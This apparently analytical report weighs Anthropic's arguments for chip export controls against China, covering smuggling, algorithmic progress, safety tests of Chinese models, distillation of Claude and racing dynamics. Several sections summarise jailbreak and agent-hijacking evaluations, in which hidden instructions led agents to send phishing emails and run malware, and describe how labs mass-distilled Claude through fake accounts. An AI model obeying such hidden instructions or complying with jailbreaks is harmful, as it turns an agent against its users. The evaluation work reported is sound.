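The OVERWATCH bill would have the most immediate effect on H200 sales, because the president can now allow or forbid them largely as he likes. The MATCH bill would take longer to have an effect, but that effect might be larger, since the bill targets China's ability to make its own chips.

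The US government has done some of what Anthropic wanted and reversed some of it. The November 2026 rule on rented chips is the clearest recent success, because it addresses one of the loopholes that the *2028* paper describes.

### The size of the gap and what gets through

By Anthropic's figures, Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, so the gap would widen even while Huawei improved. The numbers match an analysis of the two companies' product plans by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations. But they cover only the two manufacturers' output, so they are a poor direct measure of the computing power that American and Chinese laboratories can use. Nvidia sells worldwide, and Chinese laboratories use imported, rented and smuggled chips as well as Huawei's. On the other hand, the comparison leaves out Google and Amazon, which make large numbers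 of their own AI chips.

*2028* also estimates that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if the United States tightened its restrictions. This figure supports Anthropic's case better than the previous one. The present ratio is presumably smaller, and nobody outside the smuggling networks knows by how much.

Smuggling is a big business. Clark cites a $390 million case in Singapore involving servers allegedly meant for DeepSeek. Federal prosecutors later charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. In 2025 Amodei had argued that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. The Supermicro case falls between those figures, and the authorities eventually found it. But $2.5 billion is also more than twice what he estimated DeepSeek's entire stock of Hopper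 chips had cost. Smuggling on this scale could therefore supply a serious laboratory, though not a whole industry.

Chinese companies have had less need to smuggle chips when they could rent access to them abroad. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. The chips' location makes little difference to training, so the November rule could matter more than another round of limits on shipments. The rule depends on data centre operators finding out who their customers really are, which customers can hide by using shell companies.

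These leaks make it hard to judge whether the controls work. In January 2025 Amodei said that DeepSeek was not much more constrained than American companies. Three months later Anthropic called chip restrictions the primary constraint on Chinese laboratories, and in September Clark cited reports that DeepSeek had struggled to train its next model on Huawei chips as evidence of the controls' "efficacy". The earlier and later claims can both be true, because DeepSeek trained its early models on chips it had bought before the rules tightened. But the claim that the controls work is then hard to refute, because supporters can attribute a good Chinese model to gaps in the controls and a late one to their success.

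A fairer test of the controls is whether the American lead grew as China's stockpiled chips aged. Clark told Congress that R1 had temporarily cut the lead from 18 months to six, and that DeepSeek's updated model of May 2025 was also about six months behind in most areas. A year later Anthropic put the lead at "at least several months". These estimates don't clearly show that the lead grew, but they are rough, and the lead might have shrunk without the controls. Anthropic blames smuggling, rented chips and distillation. Another possible explanation is that a large advantage in chips produces a shorter lead than Anthropic supposes.

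### Better methods and bigger training runs

Anthropic gave critics new support for that possibility in December 2026. The *2028* paper had told policymakers that most of the gains in AI capabilities "have historically come from simply using more" compute. Seven months later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outside estimates of its training compute had usually been too high.

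Kaplan was writing about a different question, whether laboratories should agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any further training. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and explained why loss alone would be a poor limit. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports, for example, that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. Most of that improvement must have come from later training.

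The 10^26 operations figure is a problem for the chip argument. About 25,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed could perform that many operations in four months. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Hopper chips in January 2025, though many were weaker versions. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the third quarter of 2026 would amount to about 80,000 chips if each cost $30,000. A large Chinese laboratory that knew Anthropic's methods could therefore probably have trained many of Anthropic's 2026 models, though perhaps not the strongest ones. Vladimir Nesov, replying to a post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), points out that "most" leaves room for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's top models, to have used more than 10^26 operations.

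The two statements do not quite contradict each other, because the *2028* paper described more than a decade of progress and Kaplan described only recent years. But by May Anthropic knew how much compute it had used for the models it had already released that year, and policymakers deciding what to do about chips in 2026 needed to know about recent progress more than the long-run trend. Other people had already suspected that the balance had shifted. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post from before Anthropic announced Mythos in April, puts algorithmic progress at perhaps 60–80% of the total.

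Anthropic's best reply is that laboratories need chips to find better algorithms. The *2028* paper already argued this, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli's analysis partly supports this reply. The independent evaluator METR had attributed 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would also have given its researchers more computing power as AI made them more productive, and that counting this cuts AI's share to less than half. Anthropic's spending on compute is also consistent with the reply. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts it at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If single training runs are fairly small, much of that money must be going to experiments and serving customers.

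The case for chip controls partly holds. Discovering a better method takes a lot of compute, so the controls can slow Chinese laboratories' own discoveries. But using someone else's method may take very little compute, and the controls do much less to stop those laboratories from using American discoveries, which spread through published papers, researchers who change jobs, and distillation.

Suppose the leader has 11 times the follower's compute, and better methods reduce the compute needed for any given ability by the same factor every year. The follower can match the leader's present models once the requirement has fallen elevenfold, which takes 12 × ln(11) ÷ ln(yearly factor) months. Estimates of the yearly factor differ widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts it at about six. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which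 looks specifically at how much less compute later models need to match earlier ones, puts it between 16 and 60.

| Compute needed for a given ability falls each year by | Estimate from | Months for the follower to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | Earlier research on 2012–2023, cited by MIRI | 26 |
| 4× | Amodei, January 2025 | 21 |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | 16 |
| 16× | MIRI, low end | 10 |
| 60× | MIRI, high end | 7 |

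The calculation assumes that the follower learns the new methods as they appear and puts the same share of its chips into training. The follower will need longer if American laboratories keep their methods secret, and less time if it buys or makes more chips while it is catching up. The highest figures are also doubtful. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objects that they depend mostly on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with less compute.

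Even so, Anthropic's hoped-for lead of 12 to 24 months is plausible if the yearly factor is about four or six. At 16 or more, the same elevenfold advantage would give a lead of less than a year. Kaplan's statement should therefore make Anthropic less confident that chip controls alone can produce the lead it wants, and more worried about how quickly its methods reach competitors. The controls would still limit how many copies of a model China could run, which may be their most dependable effect.

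### Whether controls help China make its own chips

Critics also argue that the controls will be counterproductive. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggests that the controls may be accelerating China's AI progress, because engineers who cannot get more chips learn to use their existing ones more efficiently. American companies meanwhile lose sales. A related worry is that the controls help Chinese chip manufacturing, because Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei the customers and income it needs to improve.

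Amodei replies that DeepSeek was not short enough of chips in 2024 for the controls to have been the main cause of its efficiency innovations. American companies look hard for the same savings without that pressure, because each one lets them train a better model. Scarcity probably pushes some engineers towards cleverer methods, but it also leaves them fewer chips to test those methods. Brookings' argument holds only if the first effect is larger.

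On manufacturing, Anthropic replies that China's drive to make its own chips began before the controls, and that China still cannot make enough of the most difficult components. It lacks access to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the finest circuits, and cannot produce high-bandwidth memory in large quantities. Anthropic also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's efforts to become self-sufficient. If the executive is right, Washington would gain little by selling chips to keep China dependent. Beijing's delay in approving H200 imports also suggests that China wants a domestic industry whatever America does.

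This is a good answer to the claim that the controls created China's drive for self-sufficiency. It is a weaker answer to CSIS's conclusion that the controls have sped up that drive. Even if a government has wanted its own chip industry for years, it can find building one much easier when local companies have to buy from domestic suppliers.

How much that matters depends on the time scale. If the critical years are 2026 to 2028, as Amodei believes, a Chinese chip industry that catches up in the 2030s will be too late to affect them, and the controls are a reasonable trade. But Anthropic also describes the competition as a contest with no finish line. In that case, a policy that gains the US two years now but gives China an independent supply of chips later could leave the US with less influence when it eventually wants China to agree to limits. A Chinese engineer whose rebuttal to Amodei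 appears in Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* argues that export controls may change the pace of the competition but will not shut China out. Anthropic can accept much of that argument, because a lead is only a difference in pace, but it would then need a plan for using the time it gains.

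## Anthropic's warnings about Chinese models

Part of Anthropic's case for export controls on chips concerns the models that Chinese laboratories have built despite them. The company warns that these models are less safe than American ones, that their developers make them partly by copying Claude and its American rivals, and that publishing their weights spreads dangerous abilities. These warnings often appear together, but any of them could be true without the others. For example, a laboratory could copy Claude and keep the result private, or publish a model it trained without copying anyone.

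### Tests of what the models refuse

Amodei gave the first warning in February 2025, after Anthropic tested whether DeepSeek's models would give information about biological weapons that is hard to find through Google or in textbooks. He told ChinaTalk's Jordan Schneider that DeepSeek did worse than almost any model Anthropic had tested and had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". He said he did not think the models of the time were truly dangerous in this way, though they might be within a year or so.

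Amodei gave no scores and did not name the other models, so outsiders cannot check the comparison. Cisco published a similar test at about the same time. Its researchers got DeepSeek's R1 to answer every harmful request they tried (Dyos, 2025, *Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts*). Cisco's attacks also worked 96% of the time on Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model from Meta, and 86% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-4o, so R1 was only slightly worse than Llama by this measure.

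Anthropic cites an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, that compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's refusals. The US reference models complied with 8%.

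CAISI also tested the models as agents that handle email and other tasks for a user. An attacker can hide instructions in the material an agent reads, and agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents running on American frontier models. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

The gap between 94% and 8% is too wide to dismiss, but it measures how models respond to one jailbreak, and a model that complies may still give a wrong or useless answer. The comparison also partly reflects how the developers distribute their models. CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them itself, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025), so any filters on DeepSeek's own service had no effect. GPT-5 and Opus 4 are available only through services that can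 add such filters. The fairest comparison would be with gpt-oss, which is open-weight like R1-0528, but NIST's announcement gives a single figure for the US models and does not specify whether it includes gpt-oss.

In its *2028* paper, Anthropic also cites an independent assessment from April 2026 of Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The assessors found that the model failed to refuse requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than American frontier models did. This suggests that the problem went beyond DeepSeek. But refusal rates don't measure whether a model's answers are accurate enough to help someone build a weapon.

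Newer results are more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) evaluated a model that was probably the most capable open-weight model when the Beijing company Z.ai released it that June. CAISI gave it 30 malicious requests about hacking, first directly and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them both times, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it either.

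GLM-5.2 did worse in other tests. It never refused when CAISI asked it to work on building software exploits step by step, without an openly malicious request. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones. CAISI again used closed American models for comparison, this time explicitly with their developers' extra filters switched on, and added no filters to the Chinese models. It chose this setup because it matches what people get when they run an open model themselves. The results are therefore a good guide to the risk to the public, but they don't reliably show whether Chinese developers train their models less carefully.

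Except for Cisco's, these comparisons do not separate the effect of being Chinese from the effect of being open-weight. That distinction matters a great deal to Anthropic's argument, because chip controls apply to China and not to Meta, but it may not matter to someone deciding whether to worry about a downloadable model.

The Chinese government's influence is easier to see in censorship. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. It found separately that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. These findings are good evidence for Anthropic's premise that governments impose their values on AI built under their authority, but weak evidence of whether a model would help a terrorist.

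### What Chinese laboratories do about safety

Anthropic also says that, as of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any results from safety evaluations, and none had disclosed tests related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Publishing results lets outsiders check a company's claims, but a count of publications can miss unpublished tests. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills without releasing the results, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

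Chinese institutions have also tested Chinese models, and some of their findings support Anthropic's warnings. In July 2025, CAICT, a state-linked research institute, released evaluations of 15 models from three companies, including DeepSeek. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT's tests have found high risks, but that CAICT has anonymised most of the results. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that a state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

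Chinese safety promises are also growing in number. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, signed voluntary commitments, and five more joined when the organisers updated them in July 2025. That same month, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks. The government has also revised its AI safety framework to focus much more on open-source models (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

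AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek was absent from the second round of the Chinese commitments. None of the Chinese companies that signed international commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul had fulfilled them. Compliance outside China was also patchy. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* judges that the leading American companies' safety frameworks "have weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who decides.

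Anthropic is right that American laboratories disclose more, and the tests suggest that the public versions of their best models are harder to misuse. The difference may not last. By May 2026 Concordia AI was reporting that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated, and GLM-5.2 is some evidence that the safeguards are improving. A policy that assumes Chinese laboratories will always be careless could miss a chance to encourage the ones that are improving.

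### How copying works and what Anthropic found

Distillation is cheap because the company that made the original model has already paid for the research behind its answers. It works especially well when those answers include intermediate reasoning, since the new model can then learn how to work through a problem. A developer can also use the original model to write practice tasks or grade the new model's attempts at them.

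In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of running such attacks on Claude. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges, mostly to learn about coding, tool use and carrying out long tasks. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges and Moonshot for over 3.4 million. DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, accounted for just over 150,000, less than 1% of the total.

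DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. It also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria and answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would get past Chinese censors. Anthropic caught MiniMax while it was still collecting data. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

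Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories used resellers that run large networks of accounts and open new ones when Anthropic bans the old ones. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. Anthropic says it identified the laboratories with high confidence from IP addresses, account data and, in some cases, other companies' observations, and that it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. Outsiders cannot check most of this, but the detail makes it less likely that Anthropic simply misidentified who was responsible.

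Anthropic made a larger accusation in June 2026, when it told senators that operators linked to Alibaba had made over 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks, through almost 25,000 accounts, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. In September, Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories of distillation attacks on Claude and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

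The same month, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of copying models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes the allegations against each company. For example, the agencies alleged that Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026, around the time it released GLM-5.2.

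### How much the copying helped

The number of exchanges does not show how much ability a laboratory gained from them. If each of the 16 million exchanges yielded 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion, or about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek reported training V3. That could not replace a model's basic training, but it could matter a lot afterwards, when developers use far less data to teach a model to reason or use tools. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples prepared with R1 to teach smaller models from Alibaba and Meta to reason, so even its 150,000 exchanges with Claude might have been useful.

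American claims vary about how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI. In February, Anthropic said that the Chinese laboratories' rapid advances depended "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. CyberScoop reports that the three agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured its contribution to Chinese AI as a whole. Measuring that properly would require training the same model with and without the copied data, which only the Chinese laboratories could do.

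In 2023, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result, according to *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026). If that is right, the company's leadership thought distillation would help. But ByteDance had access to restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres, so its progress since then cannot show how a laboratory would do without distillation or those chips.

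Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the company of training it on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. K3 came close to the American frontier on general tests but did much worse at hacking, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In 41 tasks based on flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so about 20 times on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

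The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's hacking skills are weaker because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, which would leave few examples in a dataset made from Claude's answers. This is plausible but unproven, since Moonshot may just have put less effort into those skills. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had used restricted Nvidia chips, which would also help explain K3's general strength.

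If The Decoder is right, Anthropic's filters limit what copiers can learn as well as what users can do. That would partly answer Anthropic's warning that distillation spreads dangerous abilities without the safeguards. Still, K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not block the attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, but a criminal might well find a real company that is almost as exposed.

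### China's denial

The Chinese government rejects the accusations. In April 2026 the Foreign Ministry called similar American claims groundless and a smear on China's AI industry, and the Chinese embassy in Washington said that China takes intellectual property seriously, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*. After the September advisory, the Commerce Ministry called the charges groundless and without legal basis. It called distillation a normal technical and commercial matter that the United States was politicising, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It also accused the United States of double standards and of using the issue as a pretext for monopoly, according to Citizen Digital's *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'*.

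Distillation is common, as the ministry says and Anthropic agrees. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and other American companies defended it in an open letter that July, though they distinguished legitimate uses from misappropriation in a passage Willison quotes. But the fact that distillation is common does not rebut the charge that Chinese companies used thousands of fake accounts to get around a ban.

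The legal point is stronger. Breaking a company's terms of service is not necessarily a crime, and Osmonbekov (2026) notes that US export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation. In its *2028* paper, Anthropic itself asked Congress to clarify that distillation attacks are illegal, which suggests that the law was not already clear.

The extent of the Chinese government's involvement is also uncertain. Amodei describes the copying operations as "backed by an authoritarian state". The American agencies alleged only that Beijing was "likely" aware of them, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). Sanctions on the private companies doing the copying would probably work better if the government tolerates it than if the government organises it.

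### Anthropic's position on open weights

K3 also started an argument about open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on 22 July that both companies were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. US officials were also reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign an open letter asking Washington not to restrict open weights. Some people accused Anthropic of trying to shut out cheaper competitors.

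Amodei replied in a statement for Anthropic that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous abilities "a public good" because people pay only for the computing to use them. Of the two fears he described, his main one is that an authoritarian government could have stronger AI than America. That danger does not depend on whether the model is open-weight, and the most dangerous model might be a secret one that only the Chinese army and security services can use.

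Amodei's second fear is that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will not reliably do what their developers intend. He thinks open weights can increase these risks wherever a model comes from. Developers cannot easily monitor how people use a published model. Users can also remove its safeguards, so even GLM-5.2's better results do not show what a determined user could get from it. But Amodei argues that a ban on use by American businesses would not help, since legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

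He proposed three measures instead:

- Tighter chip controls would address the first fear directly and the second indirectly.
- Deterring large-scale distillation would stop Chinese laboratories from building better models than their chips would normally allow. Amodei thinks distillation can bring them within a few months of the American frontier but not past it.
- Mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, would address the second fear. He thinks these would have to be global, which means that Beijing would have to agree.

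Amodei also disagreed with the letter's claim that broad access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. A capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly from widely available materials, while producing and distributing a defence could take years. He wants tests to settle such questions before release.

The statement is consistent with what he told ChinaTalk in 2025, when he called the question of open weights mostly "a red herring" and said a model's power mattered more. It is also more careful than the *2028* paper, which presents open release as compounding the Chinese laboratories' poor safety practices. Meta and OpenAI have published weights too, and users can remove the safeguards from theirs just as easily.

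### Chip controls or safety rules

The warning about copying partly supports chip controls, because a lab still needs chips to train on the answers it collects. But distillation also helps a lab manage with fewer chips, so the better remedies are stricter checks on who opens accounts, information sharing between companies and a clear law against fraudulent access. These would help against copiers in any country.

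Chip controls can do less about weak safeguards, because they may delay a dangerous open-weight model but do not make its developer more careful. The delay could still be useful. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. If controls lengthened that gap to a year or two, software companies would have much more time to fix their weaknesses before anyone could download a comparable model. The same delay would help less in biology, where Amodei expects defences to take years even in the best case.

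Safety rules for every developer address the danger more directly and would also cover American open-weight models. The US government could require tests of any model that companies sell or host in the United States, but it could not stop someone elsewhere from downloading an untested Chinese model. That is why Amodei wants the Chinese government to take part.

Anthropic would still want to deny Chinese laboratories chips even if they all adopted excellent safeguards, because the Chinese government could order a version without safeguards for its own use. Anthropic's case for chip controls therefore rests mainly on its fear of what that government would do with powerful AI, and a 94% compliance rate on a jailbreak test is not evidence of how the government would use AI.

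## A national lead as time for safety work

Anthropic's main argument for combining US leadership with cautious scaling is that a lead over China gives laboratories time for safety work. If American laboratories are far enough ahead, they can stop and make a dangerous model safe before China catches up. Chip controls would then themselves be a safety measure, because they extend that time.

### Amodei's six months

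Amodei made the argument most plainly in February 2025, when ChinaTalk's Schneider asked how someone who had worried about AI races for years had come to favour export controls. Amodei said he feared a race in which the United States and China were level at every stage, because AI's economic and military value would make it rational for both to keep going unless they saw very strong evidence of danger. He said a close race would also make regulation harder. Opponents of American AI safety bills had argued that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down, and Amodei called their argument "absolutely correct".

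His proposed solution was for the US to build a lead over China. With a two-year lead, he suggested, American developers might spend six months making their own systems safe and still be ahead. If the two countries were level, he saw no good options, because Americans would have to worry both that Chinese systems were unsafe and that China would use them to dominate. He wanted to create the lead mainly by holding China back, and admitted that the plan might be futile.

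In its *2028* paper, Anthropic makes a similar case for a lead of 12 to 24 months. Besides warning about rushed releases, it argues that governments in a close race may avoid regulating AI for fear of falling behind. But Anthropic says little about how anyone would use the extra time. In the paper's good scenario, the lead gives democracies "breathing room" to set rules, but it is still growing in 2028, which implies that nobody is giving up much of it to slow down for safety work.

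### How much of a lead a company can spend

A lead is the time a follower needs to match the leader's current capability. If the leader stops improving its models for a month and the follower carries on as before, the lead shrinks by a month. The longest pause the leader can take is therefore its lead minus whatever margin it wants to keep.

Suppose a new model needs six months of safety work, during which the developer stops building anything more capable. The table shows what happens in three cases.

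| Situation | US lead over China after six months | Time until a rival catches up with a company that stops |
|---|---|---|
| US 24 months ahead, all American laboratories stop | 18 months | 24 months |
| US 6 months ahead, all American laboratories stop | None | 6 months |
| US 24 months ahead, one company stops, an American competitor is 2 months behind it | 22 months | 2 months |

In the third case, the country has lost only two months of its lead, but the cautious company has fallen four months behind its competitor, which may also have built a model with the same dangers. A national lead gives a company time for safety work only if its domestic rivals hold back too.

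If anything, two months overstates the gap between American companies. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of capability, finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November reported that Anthropic's Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the usual rate, five points is about four months of progress. But Anthropic's public lead lasted only about a week. By 17 November, Epoch was reporting in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newest model had roughly tied Fable 5.2.

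Anthropic wants the United States to have a lead to deter Chinese aggression and gain leverage in negotiations, as well as to allow time for safety work. Slowing down for safety work shortens the lead left for the other two purposes. If those require the United States to stay 12 months ahead, a 24-month lead leaves a year for safety work and a 12-month lead leaves none. Amodei's example keeps 18 months of a 24-month lead, but Anthropic has not said how large a lead the United States must keep.

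The arithmetic could also be too pessimistic, because it assumes that Chinese laboratories would keep up their pace while American ones stood still. *America First*, a 2026 newsletter essay, questions that assumption. If Chinese progress depends heavily on copying American models, American companies could slow down together and keep much of their lead without a treaty. For example, if half of China's progress came from American models and methods, a six-month stop would shorten the lead by three months instead of six. *America First* describes this as speculation and suggests measuring how much of each foreign model's ability derives from American ones.

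The more Chinese laboratories depend on distillation, the stronger Anthropic's complaint about copying, but the weaker the argument that an American slowdown would let China take the lead. Anthropic's best answer is probably that China would still make some progress by itself, and that laboratories with enough chips could keep using methods they had already learned.

### A mathematical model of cutting corners

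Game theory offers some support for the idea that a larger lead makes the leader safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a level of capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. It chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

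A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone.

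When every team knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins. Its safety level is Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its capability lead over the second team and *e* is enmity. If enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.25, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25 and causes a disaster three times out of four. At the same enmity, it takes every precaution if its lead is 1 or more. The second team could try to overtake by cutting its own safety, but the extra risk would not be worth it.

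The disaster probabilities below come from the report's formulas with μ set at 2. Nobody can measure μ or *e* for the real AI industry, so only the pattern is informative.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
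| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Two results support Anthropic's case. A wider gap makes the leader safer, and in these examples fewer teams mean lower risk. If chip controls took two Chinese teams out of a five-team race, the risk with full enmity and public information would fall from 67% to 53%. There are many teams to exclude, as Gul (2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*.

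Other results from the model are less helpful to Anthropic's case. The leader's safety depends on its gap to the second team, whatever that team's nationality, and for Anthropic the second team is usually OpenAI. Holding Chinese laboratories back does not widen that gap. If enmity between teams doubles, the leader also needs twice the gap to be equally safe, so a policy that widened the US lead but made the two countries more hostile could leave the leader no safer. Anthropic might answer that American companies would mind losing to one another much less than losing to China, which would make a small domestic gap less dangerous. The model does not cover this case because it assumes the same enmity between all teams.

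Teams that know how close the race is have more reason to cut corners on safety, so the frequent public comparisons of American and Chinese models could increase the risk. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

The model also assumes that a leader will use its lead for safety, which is what Anthropic most needs to show. At full enmity, the leading team gives up its whole lead to take precautions, because it understands the risk of disaster and would suffer as much as anyone if one happened. A real company might underestimate the risk, or its managers might think that investors will punish them for a delay before a disaster would harm them.

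### How far ahead the United States is

According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. These figures agree fairly well with Anthropic's "at least several months".

Other people think the lead is much smaller. Stanford's AI Index found that the performance gap had largely closed, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which means building the parts of websites that users see. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 also finished ahead of Anthropic's previous flagship in a broader ranking. According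 to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom of a six-to-eight-month gap. But by late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind.

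The estimates differ partly because they measure different abilities. K3 did very well at building web pages and badly at the hacking tests described earlier. CAISI was unusually uncertain about K3's overall hacking skill because its estimate came from a single set of tasks. According to The Decoder, an earlier analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. All of these comparisons use released models, so they exclude anything American or Chinese laboratories have kept private.

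A reasonable estimate of the US lead over China in late 2026 is between four and nine months, much shorter than the lead in Amodei's example. If every American laboratory stopped for six months, the United States would lose most or all of its lead unless Chinese laboratories slowed down too.

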